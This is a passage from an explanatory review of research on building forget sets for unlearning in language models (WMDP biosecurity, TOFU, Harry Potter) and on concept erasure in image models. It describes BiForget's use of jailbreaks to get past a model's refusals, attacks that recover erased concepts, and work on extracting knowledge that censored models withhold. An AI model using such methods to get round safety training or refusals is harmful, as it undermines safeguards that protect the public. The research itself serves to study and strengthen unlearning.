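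Outright refusals are unlikely to end up in the forget set. A request for an age-appropriate textbook chapter gives a model little reason to refuse, and refusals tend to be short, while the pipeline keeps the longest sentences. A refusal at an earlier step could do more harm. If Llama 3 had declined to write bullet points about dangerous pathogens, there would be no chapters about those pathogens.

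Softened content is the explanation that best fits the results. A model can write hundreds of fluent chapters about preparing for outbreaks without naming a gene or laboratory technique. Pal and colleagues found that keywords alone reproduced most of the effect of WMDP's biosecurity forget set, so text without those keywords could fail even if it is all on topic. Softening would also explain why Llama 3's Harry Potter text worked, since the books contain little that a model would soften. But this is mostly an argument by elimination, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how technical each generator's text was.

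*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that RMU and NPO still work well when the forget texts are paraphrased, and suggests that unlearning depends more on "essential semantic cues" than on surface wording. This is evidence against style as the main cause, although the study didn't cover Representation Rerouting. Style might still help explain why Mistral's text worked so much better on Mistral than on Llama 3, because a model tends to find its own phrasing the most predictable.

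Zhu and colleagues have released code and data. If the release includes the texts by Mistral and Llama 3, then counting the refusals and technical terms in each would be a cheap first check. Establishing the cause would take new experiments:

- Mistral could paraphrase Llama 3's chapters, which would change the style and keep the content.
- One model could write the subdomains and bullet points and another the chapters, to see at which step the useful material goes missing.
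- A helpful-only version of Llama 3, meaning one with training to be helpful but none to refuse harmful requests, could write another set. If that set worked much better, safety training would be the likely culprit.

### The same generator with a different prompt

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the generator. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the key-facts set. It named five subdomains, then stated one "non-repetitive key fact" at a time until it had written 20,000.

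On Llama 3 with Representation Rerouting, 92% of the above-chance accuracy remained after removal with the key-facts set and 28% after removal with the textbook set. That gap is nearly twice the one between the best and worst generators on the same model (28% and 61%). On Mistral, the prompt mattered less than the generator. The key-facts set left 29% and the textbook set left 16%, while the generators ranged from 5% to 57%.

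On average, the key-facts set had no effect on Llama 3 under RMU, and even the best run had little effect. Zhu and colleagues published their best model from that combination on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where its listed WMDP biology score is 70.3%, compared with 71.0% for the original model.

Even the textbook instructions didn't keep GPT-4o-mini on the subject. Zhu and colleagues print two biosecurity samples, and neither would help anyone build a weapon. One describes how people around the world look after their health and explains that "in many Asian cultures, tea is a big part of daily life". The other recommends working with local communities and indigenous peoples on biosecurity. The tea passage reads like part of a chapter for young children, so the list of audiences in the prompt probably contributed. Two samples can't show how common such text is, and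 using the whole set still removed much of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

*From Anchors to Supervision* also varies only the procedure, comparing its own method, MAGE, with a rival called DirectQA. Both build forget sets about famous people without outside data or any language model besides the target. With NPO as the unlearning method, the target model's score on questions about those people fell from 0.678 to 0.330 with MAGE's examples and rose slightly to 0.684 with DirectQA's. MAGE's examples also did much more damage to neighbouring knowledge, lowering the score there from 0.690 to 0.404.

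### Generated text against expert and filtered text

Zhu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's sets with expert collections and with text filtered from existing corpora. The utility scores in the table are averages over both target models and three unlearning methods (RMU, Representation Rerouting and ELM).

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's expert set | 22.4 | 15.0 |
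| Textbook set | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Key-facts set | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Filtered set | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| CTFTime | – | 4.3 |

The expert set is clearly better for biosecurity. For cybersecurity, the textbook set is ahead only because of one run with the expert set, in which Representation Rerouting with WMDP's cybersecurity text cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without that pairing, the expert set averages 17.6 and the textbook set 16.8.

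The filtered sets are a weak baseline because their filters selected for "Biology" and "Computer Science", which are much broader subjects than biosecurity and cybersecurity, so one would expect over-erasure. After unlearning the filtered biology text with Representation Rerouting, Mistral scored 25.0% on college biology, the level of guessing, but still scored 37.5% on WMDP.

It's also unclear whether GPT-4o-mini filtered the biology data. The paper's main text says it did, but the appendix describes a keyword filter that other researchers had proposed, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Filter-Bio* lists the dataset as a modified version of an existing one. The low scores therefore show little about how well GPT-4o-mini can pick out relevant text.

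The Harry Potter comparison is the most favourable to generated text. Excerpts from the novels averaged 15.9, and GPT-4o-mini's textbook about them averaged 28.1. With RMU, unlearning the excerpts cut Llama 3's GSM8K score from 75.3% to 20.6%, while unlearning the textbook only cut it to 73.3%. Most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, so a model that unlearns them loses ordinary English too. A textbook about the novels mentions their characters, spells and places far more often.

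### How far the result extends

The generator experiment covers two domains and one unlearning method, with apparently one forget set per generator. The results depend heavily on the ten subdomains, which the generator picks partly at random, so a second run of the same model might produce a different ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 57%, but it could explain a good part of the gap between 28% and 43%.

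The generators might rank differently under another unlearning method. Jha and colleagues saw rankings change with the method when forget sets came from searches of training corpora. On three target models, the forget sets from one of three search procedures removed the least with SimNPO (6.8% of the requested passages) and the most with RMU (37.4%).

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in preliminary tests of Max Entropy, a method they dropped because it damaged the models' fluency. In those tests, the expert biosecurity set lowered Llama 3.1's WMDP score from 72.8% to 47.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's textbook set left it at 72.7%. If no generated text has any effect, comparing generators won't show much.

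The scores are also somewhat optimistic because Zhu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same WMDP questions on which they report results. A developer with a new domain and no ready-made test couldn't tune the method as well, and might see larger or smaller differences between generators.

All three generators date from 2024. Newer models have far more knowledge of biology, so a lack of it should limit them even less, but they may also be more likely to withhold it.

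### Other experiments that come close

The swap by Zhu and colleagues appears to be the only published unlearning experiment that changes the generator alone and then measures what the target model forgets. Xu and colleagues compared three generators on Harry Potter, but they measured how close the generated texts were to the subject, not the result of unlearning. Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model in the step that organises facts into a structured form, but the target model still supplied the facts.

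*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) used ChatGPT to write 70 statements about each of ten subjects, in place of facts from the public database Wikidata. The target model's scores on questions about those subjects fell clearly, and its general abilities held up. The paper concludes that the source of the data doesn't matter as long as the data is well selected. But it compares a database with a single language model, so it doesn't test whether different language models give different results. Its test subjects also have entries in a public database, and a generator is unlikely to give cautious answers about facts like a person's birthday. The biosecurity results suggest that the source can matter a lot when the subject is sensitive.

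## Letting the target model describe what it knows

The target model can act as its own generator, which is appealing because the aim is to remove what that particular model knows, and text from any other model can only approximate this. The evidence so far is split. Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral's own biosecurity text worked best on Mistral, but Llama 3's own text worked worst on Llama 3. Xu and colleagues nonetheless argue that self-generated data is "theoretically preferable" and built a system called BiForget on this idea.

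### The argument from gradients

The argument starts from the true forget data, meaning the part of the training data that taught the model the unwanted material. Averaging the loss gradient over this data would give the ideal forgetting gradient, $g_f$. Developers usually can't pick this data out, so they use a generated forget set, which gives a different average, $g(q)$. Xu and colleagues limit the size of the error:

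$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \le L\, W_1(q, p_f)$$

Here $p_f$ is the distribution of the true forget texts, $q$ is the distribution of the generated texts, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. If each distribution is a pile of sand on a map where similar texts lie close together, $W_1$ is the average distance a grain travels when you reshape one pile into the other with as little total movement as possible. The constant $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change as you move across the map.

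The bound comes from pairing each generated text with the true text to which its probability mass is moved. The gradients of two paired texts differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the texts, so the average gradients differ by at most $L$ times the average distance.

The next step is an assumption. Xu and colleagues suppose that the target model's text is at least as close to the true forget data as another model's text would be:

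$$W_1(q_{\text{target}}, p_f) \le W_1(q_{\text{other}}, p_f)$$

Their reason is that the target model learned from this data and the other model didn't. This is plausible, but they don't prove it or measure how far either model's text is from the training data. Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, and a model's answers to a prompt can look very different from anything in its training data. For example, one of BiForget's Harry Potter samples has Harry negotiating a contract with a villain who isn't in the books.

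Xu and colleagues conclude from this assumption that the target model's text also gives the smaller gradient error. This doesn't follow even if the assumption is true, because a smaller upper bound on an error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose texts lie on a line, each text's gradient equals its position, and all the true forget texts are at 0. If the target model's texts are all at 1, their distance from the true texts is 1 and their gradient error is 1. If another model's texts are half at −2 and half at 2, their distance is 2, but their gradients average to 0, so their error is 0.

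The bound may also be very loose. Two sentences that differ only in someone's birth year are close by any sensible measure of meaning. But if the model has memorised one sentence and was never trained on the other, their gradients can be very different, as Kim and colleagues' analysis of unknown facts suggests. $L$ then has to be large, so the bound allows a large error even when the distance is small.

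### How well BiForget works

BiForget first has the target model list important points about a domain, such as characters or concepts. It puts these points into question templates and keeps the answers that are on topic, stopping when new answers no longer add variety. In a second stage, it looks for material that ordinary questions miss by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also collects question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates, but all the forget texts come from the target model.

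To compare generators, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on Harry Potter using the target model, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B in turn. They turned the texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), projected these onto two dimensions, and measured how far the centre of each set was from the domain's name. The target model's texts were closest, at 14.94, followed by Llama 3's at 18.01 and Qwen's at 19.74. This distance measures only relevance, and probably not very well, since the Harry Potter books themselves score 36.44, further away than all three generated sets, even though the forget set is supposed to approximate them. Texts that keep mentioning their subject probably score closer. The gap between the target model and Llama 3 is also small compared with the standard deviation of the target model's score across random seeds, which is 2.76.

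The WMDP experiments do measure forgetting. Llama 3 8B is the target model, so it also writes BiForget's texts. The table compares these texts with WMDP's expert sets and the textbook sets written by GPT-4o-mini. OBLIVIATE is an earlier unlearning method by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% |
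| RMU | Expert | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% |
| RMU | Textbook | 33.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% |
| ELM | Expert | 32.2% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
| ELM | Textbook | 60.2% | 45.3% | 60.1% |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.3% | 33.9% | 57.3% |
| OBLIVIATE | Expert | 32.1% | 25.7% | 61.7% |
| OBLIVIATE | Textbook | 59.2% | 28.0% | 57.5% |
| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.4% | 26.5% | 61.0% |

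In biosecurity, Llama 3's own text removed more than the expert set with all three methods. This is nearly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found when the same model wrote textbook chapters. One possible reason is that Llama 3 softened its chapters and the jailbreaks recovered what it had left out. But the two studies used different unlearning methods for these tests, and Xu and colleagues tested removing the jailbreaks only for Harry Potter, where a model is unlikely to refuse. The one jailbroken biosecurity sample they print is a mad scientist's speech about taking over the world, with no technical biology.

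The scores also depend heavily on tuning. With ELM and the expert biosecurity set, Zhu and colleagues lowered Llama 3's score to 56.7%, while Xu and colleagues lowered it to 32.2%. With RMU and the textbook set, the scores were 49.2% and 33.0%, respectively. Xu and colleagues say they followed the earlier study's settings, yet these differences are larger than many gaps between forget sets in the table.

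In cybersecurity, however, BiForget removed less knowledge than the expert set did with every method. With ELM, it left 40% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 10% for the expert set. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama 3's weaker knowledge of the field, which makes the text it generates less representative.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with their theory. A model that knows little about a field has little to forget, and its own text should match what it knows. But in the test, Llama 3 could still choose correct answers about things its forget set had not removed. It may recognise more about cybersecurity than it can write down.

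On Harry Potter, three of the five unlearning methods preserved more of the model's other abilities with BiForget's text than with the novels or the textbook, but the model still lost most of those abilities. The best score for retained knowledge was 20.8, compared with 74.5 for a model retrained without the books. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO reduced the score to about zero with all three forget sets.

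### Asking again and checking the answers

CONFS, a method by Kim and colleagues, finds out which facts a model has learned about a person. The target model is given only the person's name and lists everything it can recall, five times. GPT-4o then breaks the answers into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, it splits a claim that Donald Trump studied at the Wharton School and has a degree in economics into separate facts about the school and the degree.

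Next, CONFS asks the target model for details missing from its first answers. If the model named a book by the person, CONFS might ask when it came out, and the model can reply that it doesn't know. GPT-4o turns each statement into a question, the target model answers it five times, and CONFS discards the statement if the answers contradict it too often. A false statement stays in the forget set if the model repeats it consistently, because users would still see it.

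With TOFU, researchers can check how complete the forget set is because they know which 400 question-and-answer pairs taught the model about the 20 authors to be forgotten. The first round of questions recovered 34.5% of those pairs, and asking for missing details raised this to 37.5%. The consistency check then cut the forget set from 757 pairs to 300 without reducing coverage, and the share of its pairs that matched something the model had learned rose from 22.7% to 43.0%.

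Kim and colleagues consider these figures conservative. One TOFU answer may combine several facts that CONFS lists separately, and the matching procedure doesn't count this as a match. In more than half of the missed answers, at least one of the facts was in the forget set. Even so, CONFS may have found nothing for up to about 31% of the answers. TOFU is also a favourable test, because the model has no reason to refuse and gives the correct answers an average probability of 0.99 when asked the original questions. Yet it doesn't produce most of those answers when asked for everything it knows.

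The next table shows the average probability of correct answers after unlearning. RWKU-style and FreeRecall-QA are simpler ways of questioning a model about a person.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent: target authors | Gradient ascent: other authors | NPO: target authors | NPO: other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TOFU pairs | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.681 |
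| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.634 | 0.580 |
| FreeRecall-QA | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.454 |

CONFS has the best balance with both methods. Without a retain set, it even looks more selective than the original pairs, which match the model's knowledge perfectly but damaged the other authors almost as much as the targets. Jha and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained on the exact text of songs and books, so closeness to the true forget data doesn't ensure selective removal. But with gradient difference, which adds a retain set, the original pairs did better than CONFS on both the target authors (0.448 against 0.521) and the others (0.843 against 0.781).

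The gains on real people were smaller. Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with the forget sets supplied by RWKU, a benchmark on public figures, for ten of those figures. With gradient ascent, the score on direct questions about them was 0.065 using RWKU's set and 0.060 using CONFS. With NPO, it was 0.080 for both. Training the model to refuse produced a larger difference, with 0.525 for RWKU's set and 0.368 for CONFS, although knowledge of related subjects also fell a little.

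These experiments compare ways of questioning the target model, and don't test whether another model would write a better forget set. RWKU-style and FreeRecall-QA also rely on what a model recalls about the person without outside data. Yet 91% of the facts in the FreeRecall-QA set were new to the target model. A model asked for everything it knows about an obscure person will apparently make up a great deal, so self-generated data needs checking before we can say it matches the model's knowledge.

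### Removing behaviours and skills

CONFS handles facts about people and other named entities, but developers may also want to remove a behaviour or a skill. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove toxic language, the ability to pick out people's names in a text, and the ability to write code. For toxicity and code, they searched automatically for instructions that make the target model produce relevant and varied examples. A small neural network learned which instructions scored well and guided the search.

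They then train a small add-on module on the examples, which makes the model better at the unwanted behaviour, and subtract the module's weights from the model. A second module, trained on a retain set, restores some of what was lost:

$$\theta' = \theta - \mu\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{retain}}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the weight changes that the modules learned, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly to apply them. The procedure can repeat these steps several times.

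On Llama 3 8B, the full method cut the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt from 69.3% to 0.3%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 65.1%. Subtracting a single module trained on existing solutions did almost as well, with scores of 1.9% and 65.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because only the full method trains on a retain set.

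In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues used the same subtraction for existing and self-generated data, adjusting its strength until the amount of forgetting was about the same. For toxicity, both forget sets started from the same prompts, but one had the original continuations from an existing dataset and the other had Llama 3's own. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing. Perplexity rose from 7.2 to 10.4 with the existing data, but only to 7.8 with Llama 3's text. With self-generated text from a different set of prompts it reached 9.6, so the choice of prompts also mattered a lot.

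For recognising people's names, the average score on four other types of entity fell from the original 0.464 to 0.280 with self-generated data and 0.228 with existing data.

This is the best evidence that using a model's own text does less damage, at least for behaviours. Xie and colleagues suggest that such text is closer to what the model learned in training. But they compared it with existing datasets, not with text from another language model, which might have worked just as well.

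Their search also needs an outside measure of relevance, such as a toxicity classifier. This measure gives some protection against refusals, because a polite refusal scores low and the search moves on. A similar search for biosecurity would need a scorer that can detect dangerous technical detail, so the developer would again depend on an expert or another model. The search also doesn't guarantee varied instructions. For toxicity, its three best were almost the same sentence, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions aren't always ideal.

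### What the target model leaves out

Safety training can make a model refuse to share what it has learned about dangerous subjects, and some developers train models to avoid political topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models to study ways to extract knowledge that a model withholds. Jailbreaks can help, but if the output contains no dangerous detail, a developer can't easily tell whether the model lacks that knowledge or is still withholding it.

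A model can fail to recall facts it has stored, even when it doesn't refuse to answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduces the failures to 11% or 12%. Recall also depends on which way round the question is asked and how well known the fact is. The latter matters for privacy requests, because most facts about private individuals are obscure.

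Asking the same question many times can still miss what the model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. In some of these cases, a score computed from the model's internal states still ranked the correct answer first. CONFS's follow-up questions are a better approach than repetition, but they only work if the model has already mentioned something to follow up on.

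For a chatbot that only answers simple questions, it's reasonable not to count a fact that never appears in 1,000 answers as a leak. The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge, because a user may already have part of the answer and need the model only to confirm it or choose between options. WMDP's multiple-choice questions test this kind of recognition.

CONFS can also put false statements in the forget set. If a model usually gives the wrong birthplace for someone but can give the right one in another context, CONFS will include the wrong one, and training on it may not remove the right one. The consistency check doesn't catch this because it only compares the model's answers with each other. A strict check can also discard true facts that the model states only some of the time. Tightening the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced CONFS's coverage from 37.8% to 34.9%.

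*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses self-generated text without needing the model to describe the unwanted concept. The model generates text freely and is trained to make its predictions on that text close to random, while ordinary training on a retain set preserves one domain, such as medicine. On Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 52.5% to 0%, whereas unlearning 40,000 listed harmful examples reduced it to 21.0%. Exclusive Unlearning barely changed average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions, which went from 36.7% to 36.1%. The model is meant to lose everything outside the retained domain, so Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised models and not for general-purpose ones.

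## Which synonyms and neighbours count as part of the concept

Few people will read enough of a 20,000-passage forget set to see what its generator left out. With image models, the equivalent can be a list of 15 phrases, so it's much easier to check what a language model counted as part of a concept.

Concept erasure trains a text-to-image model so that prompts naming a concept no longer produce it. The concept may be an artist's style, a celebrity or nudity, though researchers also test their methods on cats and churches. Most researchers use Stable Diffusion, an open model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step the model predicts the noise in the picture, guided by an embedding of the prompt from the CLIP text encoder.

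Many studies build on a 2023 method called ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion). It trains the model to match a target computed from a frozen copy of the original:

$$\epsilon_{\text{away}}(c) = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_0(c)$ is the original model's noise prediction for the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ is its prediction for an empty prompt. The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and subtracting it steers the picture away from the concept, with strength $\eta$. The formula describes the concept only through $c$, which is often a single word. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, warn that a model may still draw jeeps after "car" is removed.

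### Cats, Siamese cats and dogs

Under-erasure and over-erasure can happen in the same run. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) show in *CRCE* that a model with "cat" erased may still draw a Siamese cat but have trouble drawing dogs.

Distances in CLIP's embedding space don't follow meaning well, so erasing everything close to the target can also erase separate concepts. "Dog" is 0.419 from "cat" and 0.533 from "service dog", so any cutoff wide enough to include "service dog" also includes "cat".

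Xue and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's o1 write two lists for each target. One has 15 phrases that mean the target and should go with it, and the other has 15 similar but distinct things to keep. The researchers call these corefs and retains, but "synonyms" and "neighbours" will do here. The generator also rated its certainty about each entry on a five-step scale, which they converted to weights from 1.0 ("Very High") down to 0.2 ("Very Low"). The loss is

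$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s} C_s \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(s) - \epsilon_{\text{away}}(c)\right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} C_r \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_0(r)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the model in training and $C$ is the certainty weight. The first sum treats $M$ synonyms $s$ as if they were the target itself. The second keeps the predictions for $N$ neighbours $r$ where they were. Each training step draws a fresh sample from the lists.

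Some choices in the lists are odd. For "horse", the synonyms include "equine", but the neighbours to keep include the zebra, the mule and the donkey, which are all equines. For Tom Cruise, the synonyms include "Ethan Hunt", which is reasonable, but also "Scientology adherent" and "box-office megastar", which describe many other people. They also include "Nicole Kidman's Former Spouse", despite instructions to avoid phrases that bring in someone else.

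Training used ten entries from each list, and testing used the other five. The table shows how often a vision-language model recognised the right thing in the pictures, averaged over 20 everyday objects. After erasure, values should be low in the first three columns and high in the last.

| Method | Target | Listed synonyms | Unlisted synonyms | Unlisted neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 83.3% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
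| ESD | 3.3% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| Receler | 2.4% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE, random nearby embeddings | 26.7% | 58.1% | 62.4% | 84.8% |
| CRCE, o1's lists | 1.3% | 12.8% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

With CRCE, the synonyms used in training became half as recognisable as the others. ESD, which uses no list, left the two groups about equally recognisable. Listing a phrase therefore affected how well it was removed, as expected from the text experiments. MACE, an earlier method that also used none of o1's lists, removed more of the unlisted synonyms than CRCE did but preserved fewer neighbours.

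Even the 26.3% is probably optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $M$ and $N$ and reported the best overall, with five synonyms and three neighbours per step. Averaged over all 16, unlisted synonyms stayed recognisable in 39% of pictures, about the same as with plain ESD. Listed synonyms were recognisable in 27% and unlisted neighbours in 79%, both clearly better than with ESD. The lists seem to have reliably helped to remove the listed synonyms and preserve neighbours, but they helped much less reliably with synonyms that o1 had set aside for the test.

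The results also vary erratically with the numbers of synonyms and neighbours. All four combinations with equal numbers of each left 48% to 56% of unlisted synonyms recognisable, compared with 26% to 38% for the rest. Xue and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals from too many terms, but one of each did as badly as ten of each. Giving every entry the same weight raised the figure from 26.3% to 36.0%, which they take as evidence that weighting by o1's certainty ratings helps. They may be right, but 36.0% is also typical of the other combinations.

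The celebrity lists have a different problem, which is that their synonyms produced the intended person only about 18% of the time before any erasure. The language model had written phrases that a well-read person would connect with Tom Cruise, but Stable Diffusion mostly didn't produce pictures of him from them. Training on such a phrase removes little of him and could affect whatever the phrase does produce.

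An accurate phrase can still remove a related concept. "Gotham City antagonist" is a fair description of the Joker, but using it to erase him also left Stable Diffusion unable to draw Batman. Xue and colleagues think this happened because the model strongly associates Gotham City with Batman. A language model that chooses phrases only by their meaning cannot predict this side effect.

### Captions that must contain the name

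Language models also write captions used in erasure. Kumari and colleagues introduced concept ablation in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). They first tried raising the model's training loss on pictures of the target, but this damaged closely related concepts. They then overwrote the target with a broader or similar "anchor" concept. One version pairs the prompt "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of another cat, so the model learns to draw an ordinary cat when asked for Grumpy Cat.

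The method needs many prompts about the target concept. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) reimplemented it, following the official code and asking GPT-4o for 210 captions per concept, each containing the concept's name. That requirement rules out "A painting of starry night" as a caption for Van Gogh, however strongly the image model associates the phrase with him. Because the instruction causes this gap in coverage, a better generator that followed it would leave the same gap.

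GPT-4o, which generated the captions, also had some influence. Fuchi and Takagi had to repeat their request for Greg Rutkowski, Donald Trump, Angela Merkel and Emma Watson because GPT-4o did not produce all 210 captions at once. These are the only four living people among the 18 concepts. Shinzo Abe, Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai, who are dead, did not require repeated requests. GPT-4o may have been more restrictive about living people, though the paper gives no reason.

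Erasure worked much less well when prompts described a concept indirectly than when they named it. Fuchi and Takagi score erasure from 0 to 1, where 0 means the concept appeared in every picture. The model trained on captions about Pikachu scored 0.972 when prompts named Pikachu and 0 when they only described it. For Donald Trump, the scores were 0.972 and 0.017. Across four artists' styles, the averages were 0.928 and 0.215.

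ESD needs only the concept's name, yet it did no better on indirect prompts for styles (0.178), so the captions may not be to blame. Receler, which scored 0.415, trains against prompt embeddings that it optimises to bring the concept back, so its training isn't limited to the name. Nobody seems to have tested the captions' effect directly by having GPT-4o write half of the 210 captions without the name and keeping everything else the same.

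Receler also shows how a general test can miss over-erasure. Fuchi and Takagi found that Receler kept about 96% of the original model's score for matching pictures to unrelated everyday captions. But in the CRCE experiments, it left only 8.7% of the target's close neighbours recognisable.

### Adding pictures to the description

Some researchers think text itself is the problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, found that prompts containing "rhodesian" or "birth" could make Stable Diffusion produce nudity, though no sensible list of synonyms for nudity would include either word.

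The Co-Erasing method has the original model generate 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of nudity". It then uses both the pictures and the word in ESD's training, and a refinement step focuses on the parts of each picture relevant to the word. Attack success in the table is the share of test prompts that produced nudity, either as written or after an automatic attack altered them. FID measures how much ordinary generated pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

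| Training material | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| 4 words | 58.5% | 17.2 |
| 7 words | 38.1% | 17.5 |
| 10 words | 29.7% | 17.8 |
| 1 word and pictures, no refinement | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| 1 word and refined pictures | 17.0% | 18.8 |

Describing the concept with pictures instead of one word more than halved attack success, and refined pictures lowered it further. But adding nine words to the original one lowered it slightly more than unrefined pictures did, with less harm to image quality. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that adding words soon stops helping, although attack success was still falling between seven words and ten. The ten words were also fairly similar ("lewd", "obscene", "salacious"). When the researchers matched their pictures against a larger set of phrases from a language model, the closest matches included "fine art nude" and "body as sculpture",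 which could have been added to a longer text list.

The source of the pictures also mattered. Attack success was 33.9% when real photographs replaced the model's own pictures. This fits the evidence that self-generated text can work better than existing data, although the two sets of pictures may differ in other ways.

TICoE, a method from April 2026, expands the text and adds pictures. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, have GPT-5.0 write a bank of prompts such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each step, training uses a random weighted average of their embeddings $e_i$:

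$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The average always lies between the prompts in the bank (apart from optional noise), so the method doesn't train directly on meanings far from all of them. When "gun" was erased, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the full method, 38% without the bank, and 16% without the part that processes pictures at several scales. That last version apparently still used pictures, so comparing it with the full method doesn't measure the gain over using text alone.

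In the paper's most useful experiment, other methods used GPT-5.0's bank. The table compares the results with those from each method's usual prompts, and the preservation figures are apparently for "camera" in both cases.

| Method | Attack success, usual prompts | Attack success, GPT-5.0's bank | Cameras preserved, usual prompts | Cameras preserved, GPT-5.0's bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 36% | 20% | 87.3% | 39.7% |
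| SPM | 60% | 44% | 86.4% | 63.5% |
| FMN | 64% | 62% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ESD | 20% | 20% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 8% | 39.7% | 30.2% |

With UCE, the longer description of guns removed more guns but also more than half of the surviving cameras. It barely changed FMN's results. TICoE itself preserved 92.1% of cameras, close to the original model's 92.5%. The same generated list can therefore reduce under-erasure, increase over-erasure or do almost nothing, depending on the method. Co-Erasing's low figures also show the danger of using pictures to describe a concept, because pictures of guns contain shapes and settings that guns share with other things.

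*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) edits a picture that contains the concept to make a matching one without it, for example by repainting a Van Gogh scene realistically. It trains the model to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, both with the original prompt and with an empty one.

The tests on erased models used several attacks that search for new prompts or embeddings, and TINA+, which recovers pictures without a prompt. For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded 76% of the time on the original model, 46% to 74% on models from eight earlier methods, and never on VisualErase's model. For Taylor Swift, it succeeded 94% of the time on the model from STEREO, the best of the earlier methods, and 6% on VisualErase's. For nudity, it succeeded 39.0% to 47.5% of the time on the earlier methods' models and never on VisualErase's.

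This gain came mostly from changing what the model does without a prompt, rather than from the pictures alone. When Xiang and colleagues trained on the same Van Gogh pairs using only the original prompts, TINA+ still succeeded 66% of the time. When they used only the empty prompt, it succeeded 2% of the time. The edited pictures made that change possible because they provide a training target when there is no text.

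### A wrong list, or a gap between words and pictures

Both explanations have support, and they probably apply to different failures. If someone brings a concept back by typing an unusual phrase, better coverage in text may be enough. STEREO automatically searches for token embeddings that revive the concept, then trains against them. On Van Gogh's style, five of the six prompt and embedding attacks then failed completely, and the sixth succeeded 4% of the time. But TINA+, an attack that needs access to the model itself, still succeeded 46% of the time, so the model could evidently still produce the style. Someone who only types prompts into a website can't run that attack, but it matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download.

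The best list also depends on the kind of image model. *EAR* (2025) argues that the word "nudity" covers a wide range of related content in diffusion models like Stable Diffusion, but that single words are too narrow for autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence.

An experiment to separate the two explanations would keep the image model, erasure method, number of phrases and amount of training the same. It would compare lists from two or more language models with a list of ordinary phrases that researchers had found by checking what the original image model draws. It would use each list with and without pictures, and test unlisted synonyms, close neighbours and recovery without a prompt. If the checked list closed most of the gap without pictures, the problem would be the phrases the language models chose. A large gap that remained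 until the pictures were added would instead point to a limit of using text alone. Each language model should write several lists, since CRCE's results varied so much between settings.

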